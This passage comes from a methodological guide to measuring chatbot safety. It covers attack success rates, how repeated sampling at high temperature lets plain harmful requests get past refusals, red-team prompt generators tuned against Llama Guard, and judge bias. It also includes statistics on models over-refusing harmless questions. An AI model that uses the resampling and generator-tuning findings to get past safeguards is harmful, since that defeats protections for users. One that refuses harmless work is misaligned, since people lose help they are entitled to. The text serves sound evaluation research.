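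The fitted rules are approximations, reproducing between 71% and 83% of the verdicts in tests on labels from language models. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that age or education causes these differences, and they warn against using a group to predict what an individual will think. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier studies in which raters' individual habits and moral values predicted their labels better than demographics did. Values are harder to collect, though, so researchers often use demographics as a rough substitute.

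The wording of the question can also affect ratings. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, asked raters separately about harm to themselves and harm to others. Women gave higher average scores than men on both questions, and women's two scores were closer together than men's. A single question about whether something is "harmful" would have left raters to choose whose harm to consider. The results may not carry over to text, but an evaluator can easily avoid this ambiguity by specifying whose harm she means.

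The evaluator can start with the responses her raters disagree on and ask them which words in the policy they based their verdicts on. If a rater has judged the user's request instead of the response, the evaluator can correct the label. If two raters read the same phrase differently, she should revise the rule and have them label those responses again. Unclear wording and different values are often hard to tell apart, because making a rule clearer can mean choosing a side. For example, if she rules that a satirical column counts as misinformation once someone removes its satire label, she has settled a disagreement about how much satire is worth protecting.

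Most researchers settle the remaining disagreements by majority vote, which can hide a smaller group's objections. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had rules identifying conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority did not. Suppose a majority of all raters objects to 30 of 1,000 test responses, and most raters in one region object to another 40 because those responses make false claims about local elections there. A majority vote gives a harmful response rate of 3%, while including the regional objections gives 7%. If the raters from that region know the local voting rules and the others don't, the disagreement is partly about facts, and the evaluator should follow the better-informed raters. If all the raters know the facts and disagree only about how much harm the claims would do, the evaluator should report both rates.

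## Scoring the test and comparing models

Once the judge has scored every response, the evaluator calculates the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of responses scored as harmful. Suppose her misinformation test gives an ASR of 3% for one chatbot and 5% for another. The claim that the first chatbot is safer covers responses she hasn't seen as well as the ones she has.

### What an attack success rate estimates

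Chouldechova and colleagues compare measuring attack success rates (ASRs) to running a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years and 40% of those on the old one do, doctors care because the figures estimate survival among future patients. Comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would not show which works better, however many patients took part. Many published comparisons of ASRs also compare rates that measure different things, and this is hard to notice because researchers rarely specify what their rates estimate.

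To specify it, Chouldechova and colleagues use a threat model with three parts. The success criterion, $s$, defines which responses count as harmful. The goal distribution, $\mathcal{D}$, describes which harmful requests matter and how common each one is. The conditions, $\mathcal{C}$, describe what the attacker knows and can do, such as whether they can change the model's settings. If the attacker makes one attempt at each request, the ASR estimates

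$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[s(R; P) = 1\right]$$

Here $P$ is a request drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ and $R$ is the target model's response to it under the conditions $\mathcal{C}$. In practice, a list of prompts approximates $\mathcal{D}$ and the judge approximates $s$, and either approximation can be poor.

For the misinformation test, $s$ is the second draft of the evaluator's policy. Her goal distribution might be the requests that members of the public would make for notices, articles and posts, given that they send one message and can't change the chatbot's settings. If she were worried about professional propagandists instead, she would need different requests and conditions, and the ranking of the two chatbots could easily reverse.

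Published lists of test prompts may not represent what people ask chatbots. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the lists' prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The rate of harmful responses measured on these lists therefore doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user will see one. Because the queries came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show how much the lists differ from real misuse.

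The goal distribution also affects comparisons between harm categories. A model may fail more often on hate than on adult content only because someone wrote harder prompts about hate. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The comparison would make sense if both sets of prompts reflected what users ask, since the failure rates would then show which kind of failure is more common in use.

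Two different tests can still be comparable. To measure toxic speech in Canada, an evaluator needs one definition for both English and French, but different prompts and perhaps different judges for each language. Running the same test on an older and a newer model can give a misleading comparison, for example if the developer trained the newer model on the test items.

### How repeated attempts change the rate

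In many studies, the ASR is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

A request that succeeds 1% of the time therefore has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

Huang and colleagues reported that a new attack on a Llama 2 model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.89, against 0.31 for an established one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the researchers had scored the two attacks differently. For the new attack, they had collected 392 responses to each request and scored the most harmful-looking one. For the established attack, they had scored a single response. The first figure therefore estimates how often at least one of 392 responses is harmful, and the second estimates how often a single response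 is. The new attack may still be better, but these figures don't show it. Giving both attacks 392 attempts would have been fairer.

Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 100 requests and two Llama 2 models. They varied the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words, including temperature. With one attempt per request, the ASR stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. When they counted a request as successful if any of 49 attempts worked, the rate rose with temperature. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on each attempt, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which adds up over 49 attempts.

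The same effect can reveal a difference between two models that look equally safe. Suppose chatbot A has a 1% chance of responding harmfully each time it gets any request on a list, while chatbot B always complies with one request in 100 and never with the others. With one attempt per request, both have an expected ASR of 1%. With 392 attempts per request, A's expected ASR is 98% and B's is still 1%.

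Repeating a plain prompt can succeed almost as often as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 the 160 prompts by Chu and colleagues, unaltered, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. Chu and colleagues had also allowed about 50 attempts, and their best jailbreak reached 88% on this model, while most others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and 83% overstates how unsafe the model is because many of the prompts are not clearly harmful. But Chu and colleagues had compared their jailbreaks with sending each unaltered prompt only once, which made the jailbreaks look more powerful than they were.

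Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect with 50 requests from AdvBench. Llama 2 refused all of them when asked once. When the researchers made each request 100 times, at the default temperature of a popular program for running models, a language-model judge found at least one success for half of the requests. One of the researchers read the responses and put the figure at roughly 42%. Counting every response without a refusal phrase as a success gave 100%, partly because some incoherent responses contained no refusal.

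Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on another model, Vicuna. The first succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each, and the second on 64% with up to 25. When they allowed each attack five responses, the first succeeded on 66% and the second on 16%. They had also cut the second attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. They didn't repeat the experiment to see how much the rates vary by chance.

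More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless responses about 39.5% of the time. A model that never produced a harmful response could then have an ASR of nearly 40%. Evaluators who count an attack as successful if any attempt succeeds should therefore check the responses the judge flagged, because the judge's error rate on single responses greatly understates the effect of its mistakes on the ASR.

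The right number of attempts depends on which users the evaluator is worried about. A voter who wants to know where to vote will probably ask once, while someone running a disinformation campaign can ask many times. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how the success rate rises with the number of attempts, which covers both cases. They also recommend allowing as many attempts for the plain request as for the attack.

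### How many prompts a comparison needs

Even with matching threat models, a small test often can't distinguish two fairly safe models. Suppose one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a one-sided significance test at the 5% level. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%, and with HarmBench's 400 text items, it is 18.7%.

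Setting an upper limit on one model's rate of harmful responses takes fewer prompts. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 independent prompts, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 0.57%. This limit applies only to requests like those in the test, as scored by the same judge.

She also has to decide whether to count prompts or responses. Anthropic reported that Claude 2, an early model, had given a response worse than a standard refusal for four of 328 prompts. Kaur points out that the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and that the company didn't publish how many of those were harmful. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the share of harmful responses could be from 0.2% to 1.2%. This share is more relevant to users because they receive individual responses.

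Similar prompts provide less information than independent ones. A standard approximation for the effective number of prompts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts, $m$ is the average number in each group of similar prompts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group. The evaluator's plan for the misinformation test had 600 prompts on 15 topics, or 40 per topic. With a correlation of only 0.1 within topics, those 600 prompts would be about as informative as 122 independent ones. She would learn more from adding topics than from adding formats or regions to the topics she has.

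She can learn more from the same prompts by running both chatbots on all of them and keeping the result for each prompt. Suppose chatbot A fails on 18 of the 600 prompts (3%) and chatbot B fails on 30 (5%). If both fail on 14 of the same prompts, then only A fails on four and only B fails on 16. If the chatbots were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time, assuming the prompts are independent. If both fail on only two of the same prompts, the split is 16 to 28, and the chance rises to about 10%. The failure rates are the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only the rates can't tell how strong the evidence is.

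### Coverage, diversity and fidelity

In a policy-based test, the generator chooses its own prompts, so it can raise the ASR by repeating whatever works. Hu and colleagues therefore propose three further measures.

Coverage is the share of policies that the generator can get the target model to break often enough:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{PL}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\left[x_{p,l} > N\right]$$

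Here $P$ is the number of policies and $L$ is the number of languages. The generator has a fixed budget of prompts, and $x_{p,l}$ is the number of distinct successful prompts it finds for policy $p$ in language $l$. The term in brackets is 1 if $x_{p,l}$ exceeds a threshold $N$, and 0 otherwise. Two prompts are distinct if they share few enough pairs of neighbouring words. If a generator tested only in English exceeds the threshold on nine of Llama Guard's 14 policies, its coverage is 9/14, or 64.3%.

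Diversity is the average number of topics among the successful prompts:

$$\text{Diversity} = \frac{\sum_{p,l} n_{p,l}}{PL}$$

To find $n_{p,l}$, Hu and colleagues take up to 1,000 successful prompts for a policy and language, use a program to group those with similar meanings, and count the groups.

Fidelity measures how closely the prompts resemble what real users write. It relies on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts a text. For a text of $T$ predicted words or word fragments,

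$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\log \pi(x_{k+1}\mid x_{1:k})\right)$$

where $\pi(x_{k+1}\mid x_{1:k})$ is the probability that the model gave to the next piece of text after seeing the earlier ones. If the model were always choosing evenly among 20 possibilities, the perplexity would be 20. Strings of gibberish have a very high perplexity. Hu and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2, on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and then compared perplexities:

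$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{\text{PPL}_{\mathcal{D}}}{\text{PPL}_p}$$

Here, $\text{PPL}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the perplexity of the real prompts and $\text{PPL}_p$ is the perplexity of the prompts generated for policy $p$. A fidelity of 0.5 means roughly that the generated prompts have twice the perplexity of the real ones.

Hu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. They used the generator first as it was and then after tuning it on prompts that had succeeded against this target model. By choosing different training examples, they could also tune it for diversity, fidelity or both:

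| Generator | Coverage | Mean ASR | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 64.3% | 21.1% | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| Tuned for success only | 92.9% | 56.2% | 181.9 | 0.433 |
| Tuned for success and diversity | 85.9% | 52.5% | 346.4 | 0.436 |
| Tuned for success and fidelity | 85.9% | 50.9% | 169.2 | 0.553 |
| Tuned for all three | 85.9% | 48.4% | 321.0 | 0.506 |

The figure of 85.9% is probably a slip, since 12 of 14 policies is 85.7% and no other whole number comes as close.

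Tuning the generator only for success produced the highest ASR, but the prompts covered fewer topics and sounded less like those of real users. A generator that has to spread its attempts over new topics, or avoid odd phrasing, gives up some of its most effective prompts. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing the balance by purpose, prioritizing coverage to discover risks, diversity to produce prompts for training a safer model, and fidelity to estimate how often a public product will fail.

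They describe the tuned generator as Pareto-optimal, meaning no measure could improve without another getting worse. The table supports only the weaker claim that tuning for all three measures improved on the untuned generator in every column. Its five rows can't rule out a better generator that nobody has built.

### Problems with the three measures

Coverage depends on both the generator's strength and the target model's weakness, which is why tuning the generator raised coverage. Comparing models therefore requires using the same generator on all of them. That generator should not have been tuned against one of the models, because it will have learned that model's particular weaknesses.

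Kaur argues more generally that a high ASR alone doesn't make an attack a good test. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones. A failure is then nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If the attack instead succeeded 85% of the time against safe models, a failure would be only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model, even though the ASR on unsafe models would still be 90%. Kaur recommends trying the attack on a reference model known to be capable of the harm and estimating how often it succeeds against acceptable models.

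The thresholds are also arbitrary. Hu and colleagues define coverage with a budget of 10,000 prompts and a threshold of 1,000 successes, or 10%. Their experiment used 20,000 prompts per policy and kept the 10% rule, which raised the threshold to 2,000 successes. With the original threshold of 1,000, a success rate just above 5% would have been enough, so the same results could have produced higher coverage.

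A threshold can also exaggerate small differences. With the untuned generator, Llama 3.1 8B had a coverage of 64.3% and Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B had 71.4%. That seven-point gap amounts to one policy, and the models' mean ASRs differed by only 1.3 points (21.1% and 22.4%). The threshold can hide serious failures too. If a model broke the policy on child sexual exploitation in response to 9% of prompts, that policy would count as uncovered, just as if the model had never broken it. Reporting the ASR for each policy alongside coverage would avoid both problems.

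The mean ASR in these results is also not comparable with most published ones. Hu and colleagues count a prompt as successful only if it leads to a violation in all five attempts. A prompt that leads to a harmful response half the time has about a 3% chance of being counted under this rule, compared with about 97% if one harmful response in five were enough. The strict rule therefore gives a much lower rate than users would experience from the same prompts.

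Measured diversity depends on how similar two prompts must be to count as the same topic. A loose setting would put every prompt in one topic, while a strict one would make almost every prompt its own topic. At every setting Hu and colleagues tried, the generator tuned for diversity found more topics than the one tuned only for success. The ranking of the two generators is therefore more trustworthy than the number of topics. A topic count also doesn't show whether the generator found the important topics. For example, a generator could find 300 topics under the elections policy without producing any prompts about polling places.

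Fidelity is a narrower measure than its name suggests. ShareGPT records mostly what ordinary people asked ChatGPT, so prompts that sound like ordinary use score higher, whether or not real attackers write that way. The score also doesn't depend on what a prompt asks for, so a smoothly written request that nobody would make can score well. Very predictable text could score above 1 and appear more realistic than real prompts. The improvement from 0.475 to 0.506 is small, since prompts at the higher score still have about twice the perplexity of real ones. A reviewer can judge realism better by reading a sample of the prompts than by using this formula.

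The most serious problem is that Llama Guard supplies both the policies and the judge. If its policies leave out a kind of harm, the generator won't target it and the judge won't flag it, so coverage could reach 100% without revealing the omission. Deniz and colleagues found signs of this when they scored responses to their own safety prompts with two judges. On average, Llama Guard 4 rated 96.0% of the responses safe, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard rated 75.1% safe. They attribute the difference partly to Llama Guard's more lenient threshold and partly to its lack of categories for manipulation, harassment and toxicity. Some models' rates in this comparison don't match the paper's main results, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The two judges still ranked the models in much the same order.

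Tuning the generator on Llama Guard's verdicts can also teach it to produce responses that the judge wrongly flags. This could account for some of the rise from 21.1% to 48.4%. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a different judge for the final score from the one that guided the attack. Hu and colleagues could have checked for this problem by having people label a sample of the successes from before and after tuning.

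With a single misinformation policy, coverage can only be 0% or 100%, so an evaluator would do better to measure it across her 15 topics. She could count a topic as covered if at least one response breaks the policy and a person confirms the violation. Coverage would then show her which topics the chatbot fails on, but she would still need the ASR to know how often it fails.

### Over-refusal as a second score

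A chatbot that refused every request would have an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% but would be useless. Any comparison of models therefore also needs to test for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis includes harmless requests for this reason.

Deniz and colleagues included such a check in SSP-Bench. Their program wrote questions that use alarming vocabulary but are safe to answer, and selected 684. Two people reviewed a sample of 200 and both marked 198 as harmless. Among the models tested, the correlation between the safety ranking and the over-refusal ranking was 0.836, where 1 would mean the same order. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. These are some of the results:

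| Model | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.4% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 67.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99.1% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5 | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| Claude 4.5 | 93.2% | 96.8% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 55.5% | 100.0% |

Newer models have replaced most of these. Claude 3.5 and Qwen 3.5 look better than GPT-5 on the safety column alone, but Claude 3.5 also refused about a third of the harmless questions, and Qwen 3.5 about a sixth.

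However, a model can refuse fewer harmless questions without being less safe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was as safe as Claude 3.5 and answered many more harmless questions, so at least some of Claude 3.5's refusals did not make it safer. Claude 4.5 likewise did better than GPT-4o on both safety and over-refusal.

A second study, *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), found no trade-off. Across 21 models, the correlation between the share of harmless requests refused and the share of harmful requests carried out was −0.032. A trade-off would have made it clearly negative. The share of harmless requests refused ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, but several models carried out almost no harmful requests, and a correlation is hard to detect when many models are bunched near zero on one measure. SSP-Bench favoured harmful prompts on which models differ, which probably made the relationship easier to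 see. The studies also covered different models. Since their results disagree, an evaluator can't reliably infer over-refusal from the ASR and has good reason to measure it directly.

She should report the two scores separately. In the table, the two columns average 83.6% for Claude 3.5 and 82.1% for GPT-4o, which hides that one model refuses too much and the other too little. Deniz and colleagues found that HELM Safety mixes the two scores in this way. One of its five tests, XSTest, measures over-refusal, and it ranked about three-quarters of model pairs in the opposite order from SSP-Bench's safety test.

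If one chatbot is better on both scores, the choice is easy. Otherwise, it depends on what the chatbot will be used for. A city that wants a chatbot to answer questions about voting might accept more refusals to avoid giving voters the wrong polling place, while a newspaper that wants help with satire might not.

The harmless prompts should cover the same subject as the policy under test. In SSP-Bench, models refused on average 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination but 3.3% of those about illegal activities, so an overall refusal rate depends on the mix of subjects. For the misinformation policy, the evaluator could use requests to correct a rumour about the voting date, write an obviously absurd satire, or explain how a past hoax spread. She also needs a rule for partial answers, because a chatbot that explains the hoax but refuses to quote it has neither fully answered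 nor fully refused.

### What a report must state

For two results to be comparable, readers need to know that both estimate the same thing and that the measurements are good enough to detect a difference. Chouldechova and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, and Kaur each list what a report should contain, and their lists overlap a good deal. Combined and applied to the misinformation test, they might produce a record like this:

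| What to state | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Success criterion | Second draft of the misinformation policy, with its full text and date |
| Prompts | 600, from 15 topics, four formats and ten countries; how the evaluator generated, checked and rejected them |
| Target models | Exact version of each, with standing instructions, temperature and maximum response length |
| Attacker's access and attempts | One message, no access to settings, one response per prompt, no retries |
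| What the rate counts | Share of prompts whose response breaks the policy, with equal weight for each topic |
| Judge | Model, version, instructions and cutoff; error rates on a human-labelled sample from each chatbot |
| Results | 18 of 600 and 30 of 600, with margins of error that allow for similar prompts, and the number of prompts that defeated both |
| Over-refusal | Number of harmless requests that each chatbot refused, out of the same 200 |

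Each entry alone can change a result, as the judge and its cutoff did in the experiment by Wan and colleagues. Weighting topics equally also gives a different average from weighting prompts equally, unless every topic has the same number of prompts.

A report on multi-step attacks needs more detail, such as the number of separate searches, the rule for stopping, and any use of other models to write or choose prompts. Kaur warns against counting each message in such an attack as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, adjusting each one to the previous reply, has run one trial, and a second trial requires starting over.

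Readers can rescore saved responses with a different judge or policy, but they can't tell how a model would have responded to attempts nobody made. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the data from the earlier studies were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

Published reports still fall far short of this standard. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine documents reported how strongly results on similar prompts were correlated.
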